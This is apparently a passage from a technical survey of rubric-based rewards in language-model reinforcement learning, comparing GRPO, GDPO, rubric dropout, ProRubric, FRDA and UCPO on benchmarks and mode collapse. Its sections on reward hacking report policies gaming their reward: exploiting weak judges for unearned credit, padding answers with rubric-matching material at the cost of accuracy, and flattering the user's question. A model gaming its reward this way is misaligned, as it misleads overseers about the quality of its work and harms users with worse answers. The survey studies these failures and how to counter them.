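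Rubric scores also tie more often than the number of possible verdict patterns suggests. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using the same judge to rank responses. A ranking was correct if it placed responses that truly met more criteria higher. When they averaged the judge's confidence that a response met each criterion, the full ranking was correct for 75.3% of the groups in one dataset. When they counted yes-or-no judgments instead, the figure fell to 31.4%. They note that counting produces many ties.

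GRPO also cannot use much of the variation in rubric scores, because it compares only responses to the same prompt. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) examined two datasets in which differences between such responses accounted for between 9% and 20% of the variance in rubric points, depending on the group size. Differences between prompts accounted for the rest. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that tied groups contribute nothing even when the scores are high, so a model that meets every criterion on every attempt stops learning from the rubric.

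Reports of faster training are harder to interpret. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found that progress was stable with a five-dimension rubric and a rule-based verifier, but slow with a binary reward. The binary reward came from a judge whose preferences were unstable when two outputs were both plausible, so either this noise or the lack of partial credit could explain the slow progress.

### Are many criteria harder to exploit?

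If the only criterion were acknowledging the loss, a model could earn the full reward by opening every reply with "I'm so sorry". Under the four-part rubric, that sentence earns 0.3, and the model has to meet the other criteria to get the rest. *PAPO* (2026) reports an example with a single criterion, in which a judge's three-level score for mathematical reasoning rose to its maximum through reward hacking.

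Another argument for rubrics is that if the judge makes independent random errors on each criterion, some of them cancel in the sum. With the weights in the example, the typical error in the total is about 55% of the error on one criterion. But a policy that exploits a judge relies on systematic errors, which adding more criteria won't average out. If the judge scores confident wording too highly, for example, it will do so on every criterion.

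The weighted sum has a weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, so the rubric for the bicarbonate question totals 5.3. A response that applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly and recommends the full 780 units at once would score 1.7, or 32%. A response that recommends the safe dose, explains why and warns about overcorrection, but shows no calculation, would score 49%. The dangerous response would therefore get about two thirds as much reward as the safe one.

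Huang and colleagues recognised this problem and used more than a plain sum. In their system, failing one critical criterion can cancel the reward from all the others, and improving a quality that is already good can earn less. In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers examined responses with suspiciously high scores and wrote a new rubric that detects two habits, praising the user's question and praising the reply itself. Any response with either habit then scored zero. They report that this made longer training possible, though they give no figures. The protection came from the veto and a rule aimed at known tricks, not simply from having many criteria.

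### Equal totals are treated alike

Reply 2 in the example is practical but cold, and reply 3 is warm but offers no plan. Both earn 0.5, so GRPO gives each an advantage of +0.10. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that whenever the trainer adds the rewards before normalising them, a response's advantage depends only on its weighted total. *Rubric-Grounded RL* acknowledges the same limit. The policy learns only from the combined score, although the separate verdicts help people understand that score.

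The ties that matter for mode collapse are between replies with the top score. Suppose two kinds of reply meet all four criteria, one suggesting asking a colleague to present and the other suggesting asking for a later date. Both earn the same reward of 1, just as two correct methods earn the same reward from a binary verifier. If the model suggests the colleague in 30% of its replies and the later date in 10%, the feedback described earlier favours the colleague.

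Partial credit does not weaken that feedback in GRPO, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 40% of replies earn 1 and the other 60% each earn 0.5 instead of 0, the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and the advantage of a perfect reply before the division falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The standard deviation also halves, from 0.49 to 0.245, so the advantages after the division are the same as under the binary check. Without the division, partial credit would halve the drift towards the more common suggestion.

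A rubric can even create pressure to narrow that a binary check does not, because it can reward good replies unequally. If staying under 100 words carries a weight of 1 in 10, two replies that meet every other criterion can still differ in reward by 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that a weak KL penalty magnifies such differences, so the optimal policy may almost never produce the longer reply. A developer who cares a great deal about length may welcome that, but one who gives it a weight of 1 in 10 probably has only a mild preference.

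Adding a criterion for variety to the rubric would not prevent collapse if the judge reads one reply at a time. The judge can check whether a reply contains several suggestions, but it would have to compare replies to tell whether the model makes the same suggestions to everyone.

Some developers claim that rubric training preserves variety. *Open Rubric System* (2026) contrasts its method with ordinary training on human preferences, in which entropy typically keeps falling as the policy collapses onto the responses its reward model favours. Under the rubric method, entropy fell at first, then rose and settled at a higher level. This is encouraging, but entropy also rises when a model varies its wording or its mistakes. The method also compares responses in pairs, so the result may not apply to a weighted sum. *RISE-RL* (2026) states that existing methods for open-ended tasks struggle to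 preserve diversity. Its method raised diversity in creative writing by 5.8%, but it guides some rollouts with criteria they would otherwise fail, which goes beyond using a rubric as a reward.

### Normalising each reward separately

Adding the scores also hides how much better one response is than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1). If the second earns both, the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

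Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

| Totals | What differs between the rollouts | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | One reward | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (0, 2) | Both rewards | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| (1, 2) | One reward | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

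(Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. The formula in the earlier examples would give ±1 and ±2.) A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow as developers add more rewards.

Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO can distinguish responses whose totals are equal. In their example, three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, for totals of (1, 1, 1). The advantages for each reward are non-zero but exact opposites, so they cancel when the two rewards have equal weight. With unequal weights or more rewards, responses with equal totals can receive different advantages. In the dialogue example, GDPO gives reply 2 an advantage of 0.04 and reply 3 an advantage of 0.07, before the batch step. Reply 3's advantage is higher because it is the only reply that contains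 a question, and normalising each reward separately gives more weight to a rare success.

That feature could help preserve rare qualities. It doesn't help with two replies that meet the same criteria, such as the colleague and the later date, because their advantages are equal on every criterion and therefore in total.

The experiments used two or three rule-based rewards instead of rubrics. In one, small Qwen models learned to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also separates (0, 1) from (0, 2), but the model trained that way scored 0% on formatting.

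Another experiment rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on the 2024 AIME:

| Model | Accuracy before training | After GRPO | After GDPO | Over-long responses before training | After GRPO | After GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
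| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models. In the smallest model, accuracy began to decline after about 400 steps of GRPO training, while it kept improving under GDPO. But every trained model was less accurate on this test than before training. Keeping a response short is easier than solving the problem, and under both methods the models learned to earn the length reward first, which reduced their accuracy.

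Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this condition, GDPO raised the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 57.7%, above its starting point, while GRPO reached 53.3%. More responses exceeded the limit (12.3% and 29.2%), as expected when accuracy has priority. The condition works much like Huang and colleagues' veto, since scoring well on an easy quality can no longer make up for failing at the main task.

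*What Broke & Why* reaches a similar conclusion from failed runs. Four variants of GDPO, the simplest with five separate rewards, either crashed or learned nothing useful. The paper attributes the simplest variant's failure to normalising every reward, which diluted the signal for correctness. GDPO makes the original size of a reward irrelevant, so a bonus worth 1% of the main reward counts as much as the main reward unless the developer sets the weights afterwards. Verma recommends counting the extra rewards only when the answer is correct.

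Separate normalisation doesn't guarantee equal influence either. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correlations between rewards remain. Five criteria that all favour thoroughness will therefore reinforce one another, and a single criterion for brevity will have little effect. Equal influence also isn't always better. Fan, Wu and colleagues used the true labels to rescale a judge's scores so that meeting any criterion raised the reward by the same average amount. The share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that when a judge's scores barely differ between success and failure on a criterion, enlarging that difference also enlarges the noise.

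### Training on one group of criteria at a time

GDPO needs the same set of rewards for every prompt, but rubrics often change from one prompt to the next. One conversation may call for medical accuracy and another for a question about the user's symptoms. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts all the criteria into five groups: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, awareness of context, and quality of communication. The policy trains on one group for a full pass through the data, then moves to the next. It never trains on a fixed sum of all five, so during the accuracy phase a response can't make up for an error by being complete.

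They trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others, with five runs for each setting:

| Model size (parameters) | Score with a fixed weighted sum | Score with alternating groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains were modest but consistent, and also appeared with Llama and Mistral models and with two other training algorithms. Training was also faster because the judge had fewer criteria to read. For the four-billion-parameter model, a step took 120 seconds instead of 260.

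The order of the groups mattered. Lan and colleagues tried a search that briefly trained a separate copy of the model on each group, then used the group that produced the best-scoring copy for the next full pass. Over 15 passes with the four-billion-parameter model, the search reached a score of 0.746, compared with an average of 0.712 for random orders, but took about 30% more training time. It could have left out some groups, but it used each of the five exactly three times.

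Lan and colleagues attribute the gains to a wider spread of rewards. Averaging groups that are not perfectly correlated makes high and low scores partly cancel. They measured a variance among rewards for the same prompt of 0.10 under the weighted sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups. They argue that the smaller spread gives a weaker signal and may lead the policy to "collapse" into safe, average behaviour.

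The measurement is sound, but it doesn't explain the result, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the differences within a group. A more likely explanation is that alternation changes which responses score higher. In the example, reply 3 ties with reply 2 under the sum, but it would score higher in a phase that scored only warmth and questions, and lower in one that scored only practical steps.

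Training in phases risks eroding what the model learned earlier, since each phase leaves four groups of criteria unscored. StepFun found that when it trained its speech model on two kinds of judgment in sequence, the second phase damaged what the model had learned in the first. Judging by Lan and colleagues' scores, returning to each group regularly can limit this damage, at least on health questions. Huang and colleagues also preferred stages to a single mixture, because mixing different types of task often lowered overall performance.

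The same 32-billion-parameter judge supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. When a four-billion-parameter judge supplied the reward instead, it scored the model trained on the weighted sum at 0.85, but the larger judge scored the same model at 0.63. Alternating still had a small lead in the larger judge's scores.

Neither alternating nor GDPO adds a reward for variety. In each phase of alternating, the reward is a weighted sum of the criteria in one group, so two responses with the same verdicts earn the same reward in every phase. Lan and colleagues tested each model on its most likely response to each prompt. Liu and colleagues drew 16 responses per mathematics problem, but reported only their average accuracy and length. Sorting those responses by solution method would have shown whether GDPO preserves more ways of solving a problem than GRPO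 does.

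## Do rubrics prevent collapse in practice?

In several long training runs with rubrics, the reward kept rising after the responses had stopped improving by other measures. The responses grew longer and covered more of the listed points, but they also became less accurate, less relevant or less suited to the person asking. This is a loss of unscored behaviour, the kind of collapse that rubrics seemed most likely to prevent. Experiments suggest that it happens because judges give undeserved credit, rubrics rarely penalise bad content, and a weighted sum lets a response make up for failing important criteria by meeting easy ones. The proposed remedies mostly reduce the damage without eliminating it. No one seems to have made the comparison that would settle whether rubrics prevent mode collapse.

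### Credit that the response has not earned

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained the model twice in each domain and changed only the judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded responses with the same rubrics but did not influence training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both domains.

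Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the share is 40%.

| Domain | Training judge | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
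|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The share of credited criteria that the judge credited wrongly can rise even if the judge isn't making more mistakes. Suppose it wrongly credits 40 criteria in every interval, but the number it correctly credits falls from 60 to 20 as real improvements run out. The share then rises from 40% to 67%.

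Other results show more directly that training with the weak judge went wrong. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its improvement. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. Larger policies did not help. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

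The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. They marked a multi-part criterion as met when the response met only some of its parts, inferred a statement that the response never made, or accepted a statement that was on topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

The 15% to 28% that remained under the strong judge may not all be exploitation. The strong judge's verdicts matched those of human experts about as well as the individual panel members' did. Some of the remaining rejections could be disagreements between equally good graders, although a criterion is rejected only when all three panel members reject it.

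Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested unearned credit more directly. They took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving only general statements. Two judge models still gave credit in most cases, GPT-4o-mini in 82.0% and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In a control that deleted general statements and kept the required content, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively.

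In one of their examples, the rubric requires the model to ask where a patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. An error like this can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose four responses score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the error inflated the top score by 0.2. GRPO reinforces the top response because it is above the mean of 0.5. Without the error, it would score 0.4, below the new mean of 0.45, and GRPO would discourage it.

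In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The response's credit for that criterion is the lowest of the three. Between training stages, the method also rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy most often fails.

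MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. But much of this gain can be achieved without MetaRubric. With the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO reached 70.0%, DAPO 76.6% and MetaRubric 76.8%. In a four-billion-parameter model, removing the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench-Hard accuracy score by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Adapting the rubric therefore seems to have mattered more than checking for unearned credit. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once.

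### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. If many rubrics include a criterion such as "well-organized", the policy can earn rewards repeatedly from one habit that satisfies the judge, such as opening with a bulleted summary.

The researchers trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also graded the models with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, too expensive to score every rollout. On HealthBench-Hard, the eight-billion-parameter model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, which tests answers to research questions, the score from Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak.

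Their remedy removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from each rubric at every training step. All rollouts for a prompt lose the same criteria, because responses graded on different criteria would not be comparable. If one response meets only the criterion "well-organized", it loses its lead over the others whenever that criterion is removed, while a response that does better on most criteria usually keeps its lead. This dropout does not change the average direction of the reward before GRPO normalises it, but it makes updates noisier when they depend on a single criterion.

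The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the eight-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Training | Peak | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half the criteria removed | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About half the criteria removed | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On both tests, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. Knowing when to stop normally requires the expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that does not need it. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the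 weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

In the same test, the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when the model's prompt included the criteria, more than it gave any trained checkpoint without them. The untrained model could already write responses that met most of the criteria, and much of what it had to learn from training was when to do so.

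Dropout is less effective when criteria are redundant. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and removed them together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores in both domains and at every model size. But removing too many criteria lowered scores. At a 60% removal rate, the late average on HealthBench-Hard was half a point lower than with the full rubric. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group of rollouts differed most also did worse than the ordinary rubric. With one run per condition, small differences between settings are weak evidence, but the smaller decline on ResearchQA appeared at all three model sizes.

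### Rubrics that reward only what is present

Better grading cannot protect a quality that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the reference panel to compare the untrained model with the medical model trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

The panel's separate ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The trained model's responses were also 2.8 times as long. The model had learned to cover the points in the rubric at the expense of qualities that earned little or no reward.

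The composition of the rubrics encouraged this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the total weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. After training, the model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the correctness and avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer needs but cannot list every false or irrelevant statement that a model might add. If a model adds ten claims, of which three match the rubric and two are false, its reward rises despite the two new errors.

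The size of the panel's preference depends partly on its instructions. When judging without a rubric, the panel was told to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a shorter, accurate response to a long list with several mistakes. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts heavily against the style that the rubric encouraged. The researchers also call their evidence on rubric composition correlational, because they did not train a model on a rubric with more penalties.

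A stronger judge still reduced the decline in quality. On the panel's seven-point scale, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Why adding material pays

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the same reversal to the weighted sum. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage uses the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

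Most of the decline in appropriateness came early. In a separate set of three runs, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. In one example, a user writes only "My baby has a fever," and the trained model replies with more than 10,000 characters. The reply fails both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which is not to bury the referral in a long text.

In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount to the reward whatever else the response does. If a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, correct advice on whether to seek emergency care earns 1/30 of the maximum reward, and so does a reminder to drink water. A model that often gets the advice wrong but can almost always add the reminder will find it easier to raise its reward with the reminder. Unless a criterion penalises length or irrelevance, adding material can raise the reward but not lower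 it.

Before any training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the judge's scores barely reflected either of these serious faults.

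The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups a rubric's criteria into two to five stages of a task. In a medical case, these might be ruling out an emergency, investigating the symptoms and deciding what to do next. A response earns credit for a stage only if it meets all of that stage's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose a stage has three criteria, which the policy meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the stage carries 30% of the total weight. In a plain sum, raising any of the three probabilities by 0.01 adds 0.001 to the expected reward. With ProRubric, the same increase adds 0.30 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00243 for the hard criterion, which is nine times the 0.30 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00027 it adds for either easy one.

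The researchers also trained models with other changes, to find out whether the sum was really responsible:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped into stages | 34.9 | 33.8 |
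| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter responses and different weights made almost no difference, but every reward that no longer scored each criterion separately helped. A single overall score worked well, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that an overall rating worked better than a weighted sum. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to keep the model close to its starting point on both measures.

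Still, grouping the original criteria recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 38%. In the three runs that tracked the decline, ProRubric ended at 35.3, compared with 23.8 for the weighted sum. That was still well below the untrained model, so the weighted sum cannot explain the whole decline. Missing penalties could account for some of the rest, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. ProRubric also adds up the scores for the stages, so extra material can still raise the total, and its responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

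Grouping criteria can reduce the training signal. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single stage, about two thirds of the groups of rollouts received identical rewards and so provided no training signal. A stricter rule gives up some partial credit, which is one of the main attractions of a rubric.

The harm varied greatly between domains. The table shows the change in appropriateness after training on a weighted sum, and how often two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model:

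| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Rubric training clearly improved the writing model by these measures. In science, the two judges reached almost opposite verdicts, which is a reason to be cautious about claiming that judges without a rubric reveal a response's true quality. The evidence that rubric training did serious harm is strongest in medicine, where both judges preferred the untrained model and it also did better on the physicians' criteria.

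### Qualities that fall as the total rises

A quality can decline during training even when the rubric includes it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts and sorted the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As the total reward rose, the overall score for communication style stagnated, and conciseness, which was part of that dimension, declined.

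They propose that unequal weights are the cause. If instruction following carries 80% of the weight and style 20%, a longer reply that raises the instruction-following score by 0.10 adds 0.08 to the reward. The style score would have to fall by 0.40 to cancel that gain. In the chat data, the dimensions that improved did carry much more weight than those that stagnated or declined.

Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), adapts GDPO's separate normalisation to rubrics whose dimensions vary between prompts, and gives each dimension equal weight. To test whether the normalisation mattered, they tried a plain average of the five dimension scores. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the plain average had a late-training average of 64.8, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary weighted sum. A plain average replaces one imbalance with another, and as in the tutoring experiments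 with PEARL, it worked less well than separate normalisation.

The researchers compared FRDA with rubric dropout at rates of 30% and 50%. These are average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600, with the better dropout rate for each test:

| Test | Untrained | Weighted sum | Rubric dropout | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
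| GPQA | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

FRDA was clearly ahead except in medicine, where the training rubrics were already the most balanced, which supports the explanation based on unequal weight. FRDA's total reward also rose about as quickly as the weighted sum's, so its advantage did not come merely from slower learning. But its improvement in conciseness was limited. Between steps 400 and 600, the average response length on Arena-Hard grew from 3,279 to 4,496 under FRDA, and from 3,744 to 5,180 under the weighted sum.

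Balancing the rubric's dimensions cannot restore one that the rubric omits. Xia, Xu and Shi therefore added a score from a reward model trained on people's preferences. They first removed the part of that score that the rubric dimensions could predict, so that the policy would not be rewarded twice for the same quality. This raised the late average on Arena-Hard to 79.6.

A single learned preference score, used alone, reached 77.1 on Arena-Hard, higher than any reward based only on a rubric. Arena-Hard measures overall preference, so it probably favours a reward trained to predict preferences. In CARE's emotional-support experiments, however, a single learned score did much worse than criteria written for each turn.

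### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a judge's errors do the most damage among the highest-scoring responses, because training makes those responses common.

Suppose the untrained model's responses are evenly spread in quality from 0 to 1, and the reward measures quality correctly. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the ideal policy draws 63% of its responses from the top tenth and less than 1% from the bottom half. Its responses beat a random response from the untrained model 90% of the time. If the reward ranks the bottom half in reverse order, the win rate is still about 90%. If it ranks the top half in reverse order, the win rate falls to about 60%.

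A rubric can easily fail to distinguish excellent responses from good ones, because both may meet all the same criteria. Zhang and colleagues therefore show GPT-4.1 two strong responses to a prompt and ask it to add or refine criteria that separate them. Repeating this with the two highest-scoring responses makes the rubric more demanding.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics at different stages of refinement and measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred its responses to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the model:

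| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent responses | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

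The order is the same in all three domains, which supports the theory. Directly imitating excellent responses gave win rates of 35.9% on the general prompts and 25.8% in health, better than the initial rubrics but worse than the most refined ones. The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that the two would share one standard. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench score, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose, from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the most refined one.

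### No test of mode collapse

No published study appears to have tested whether rubrics prevent mode collapse. The experiments so far measure how good the responses are rather than how varied they are. Testing the claim would require training one copy of a model on a rubric and another on a single reward, then comparing the variety of their acceptable responses.

*RISE-RL* reports the closest measurement, a 5.8% gain in creative-writing diversity over the untrained model. A judge read six responses to each prompt together and rated how varied they were on five dimensions. The study also trained a model with ordinary rubric rewards, but none with a single check or a single overall score, so it doesn't show whether rubrics preserve diversity better than a single reward. The method's extra guidance may also have contributed to the gain, since policy entropy in the larger writing model rose from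 0.9 to 3.5 during guidance and declined once it stopped.

Yang and colleagues found evidence that rubric training can narrow a model's output. Late in training on the full rubric, many responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit. Policy entropy on science prompts averaged 0.295 between steps 300 and 600, compared with 0.347 under dropout and 0.356 when similar criteria were removed together. The shared templates suggest that the model had settled on one form of response that satisfied its judge, though the entropy figures alone would not establish mode collapse. The study did not include a model trained on a single reward, so it cannot show whether the rubric made this narrowing better or worse.

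Some papers use "diversity" to mean something other than variety in the trained model's behaviour. Lan and colleagues report "rollout-response diversity statistics", but these measure how much the rewards vary within a group of 16 responses. If sixteen different plans for the grieving user with a presentation to give all earned full marks, this measure would be zero. The varied responses in *Chasing the Tail* are examples used to write the rubric, not the trained model's output. The earlier experiments on moral dilemmas compared training algorithms under a reward based on weighted criteria, so they do not compare a rubric with a single reward.

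Some remedies for reward hacking could make mode collapse worse. When a rubric breaks ties between excellent and good responses, training with a weak KL penalty may almost eliminate the good ones. This is an improvement if their lower scores reflect real faults, but the model loses acceptable answers if the scores reflect only GPT-4.1's preferences.

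## Which changes to the training objective keep several answers alive?

A rubric changes which responses earn reward. Another group of methods keeps the right-or-wrong check and changes how training uses the result. Suppose all eight rollouts for a problem pass the verifier, six by method A and two by method B. GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero, so it does nothing to keep B in use. Doing so requires information beyond pass or fail, such as which rollouts share a method. The source of that information largely determines where each remedy works.

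### Favouring unlikely correct answers

In Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for using correct answers unevenly. The penalty is the KL divergence between an even split and the policy's current split among correct answers. It is zero for an even split, 0.14 for a 75 to 25 split and 1.6 for 99 to 1.

UCPO moves some of the advantage from high-probability correct responses to low-probability ones. It uses the policy's probability for each response, so it doesn't need to test whether two responses use the same method. Suppose a group contains three correct responses that use method A, one that uses method B, and four wrong answers, and that responses using the same method are equally likely. GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of +1. At the strength used in the experiments, UCPO gives each A response +0.93 and the B response +1.20.

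The three As together still get 2.8 and the B gets 1.2, so A's lead keeps growing in the simple softmax model, at 80% of its speed under GRPO. UCPO also changes nothing in a group where every rollout is correct, because there is no advantage to redistribute. Lochab and colleagues report that UCPO kept the correct outputs nearly even in their toy policy, a result this calculation doesn't explain.

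With real solutions, the policy's probability is only a rough guide to how unusual the method is. Two long solutions can easily differ by 10 nats in log-probability, which makes one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Taken literally, the formula then gives nearly all the extra weight to the least likely correct response, even if only its wording is unusual. The harm is limited, because with four correct rollouts that response gets +1.6 and the others still get +0.8 each.

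The results are still encouraging. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
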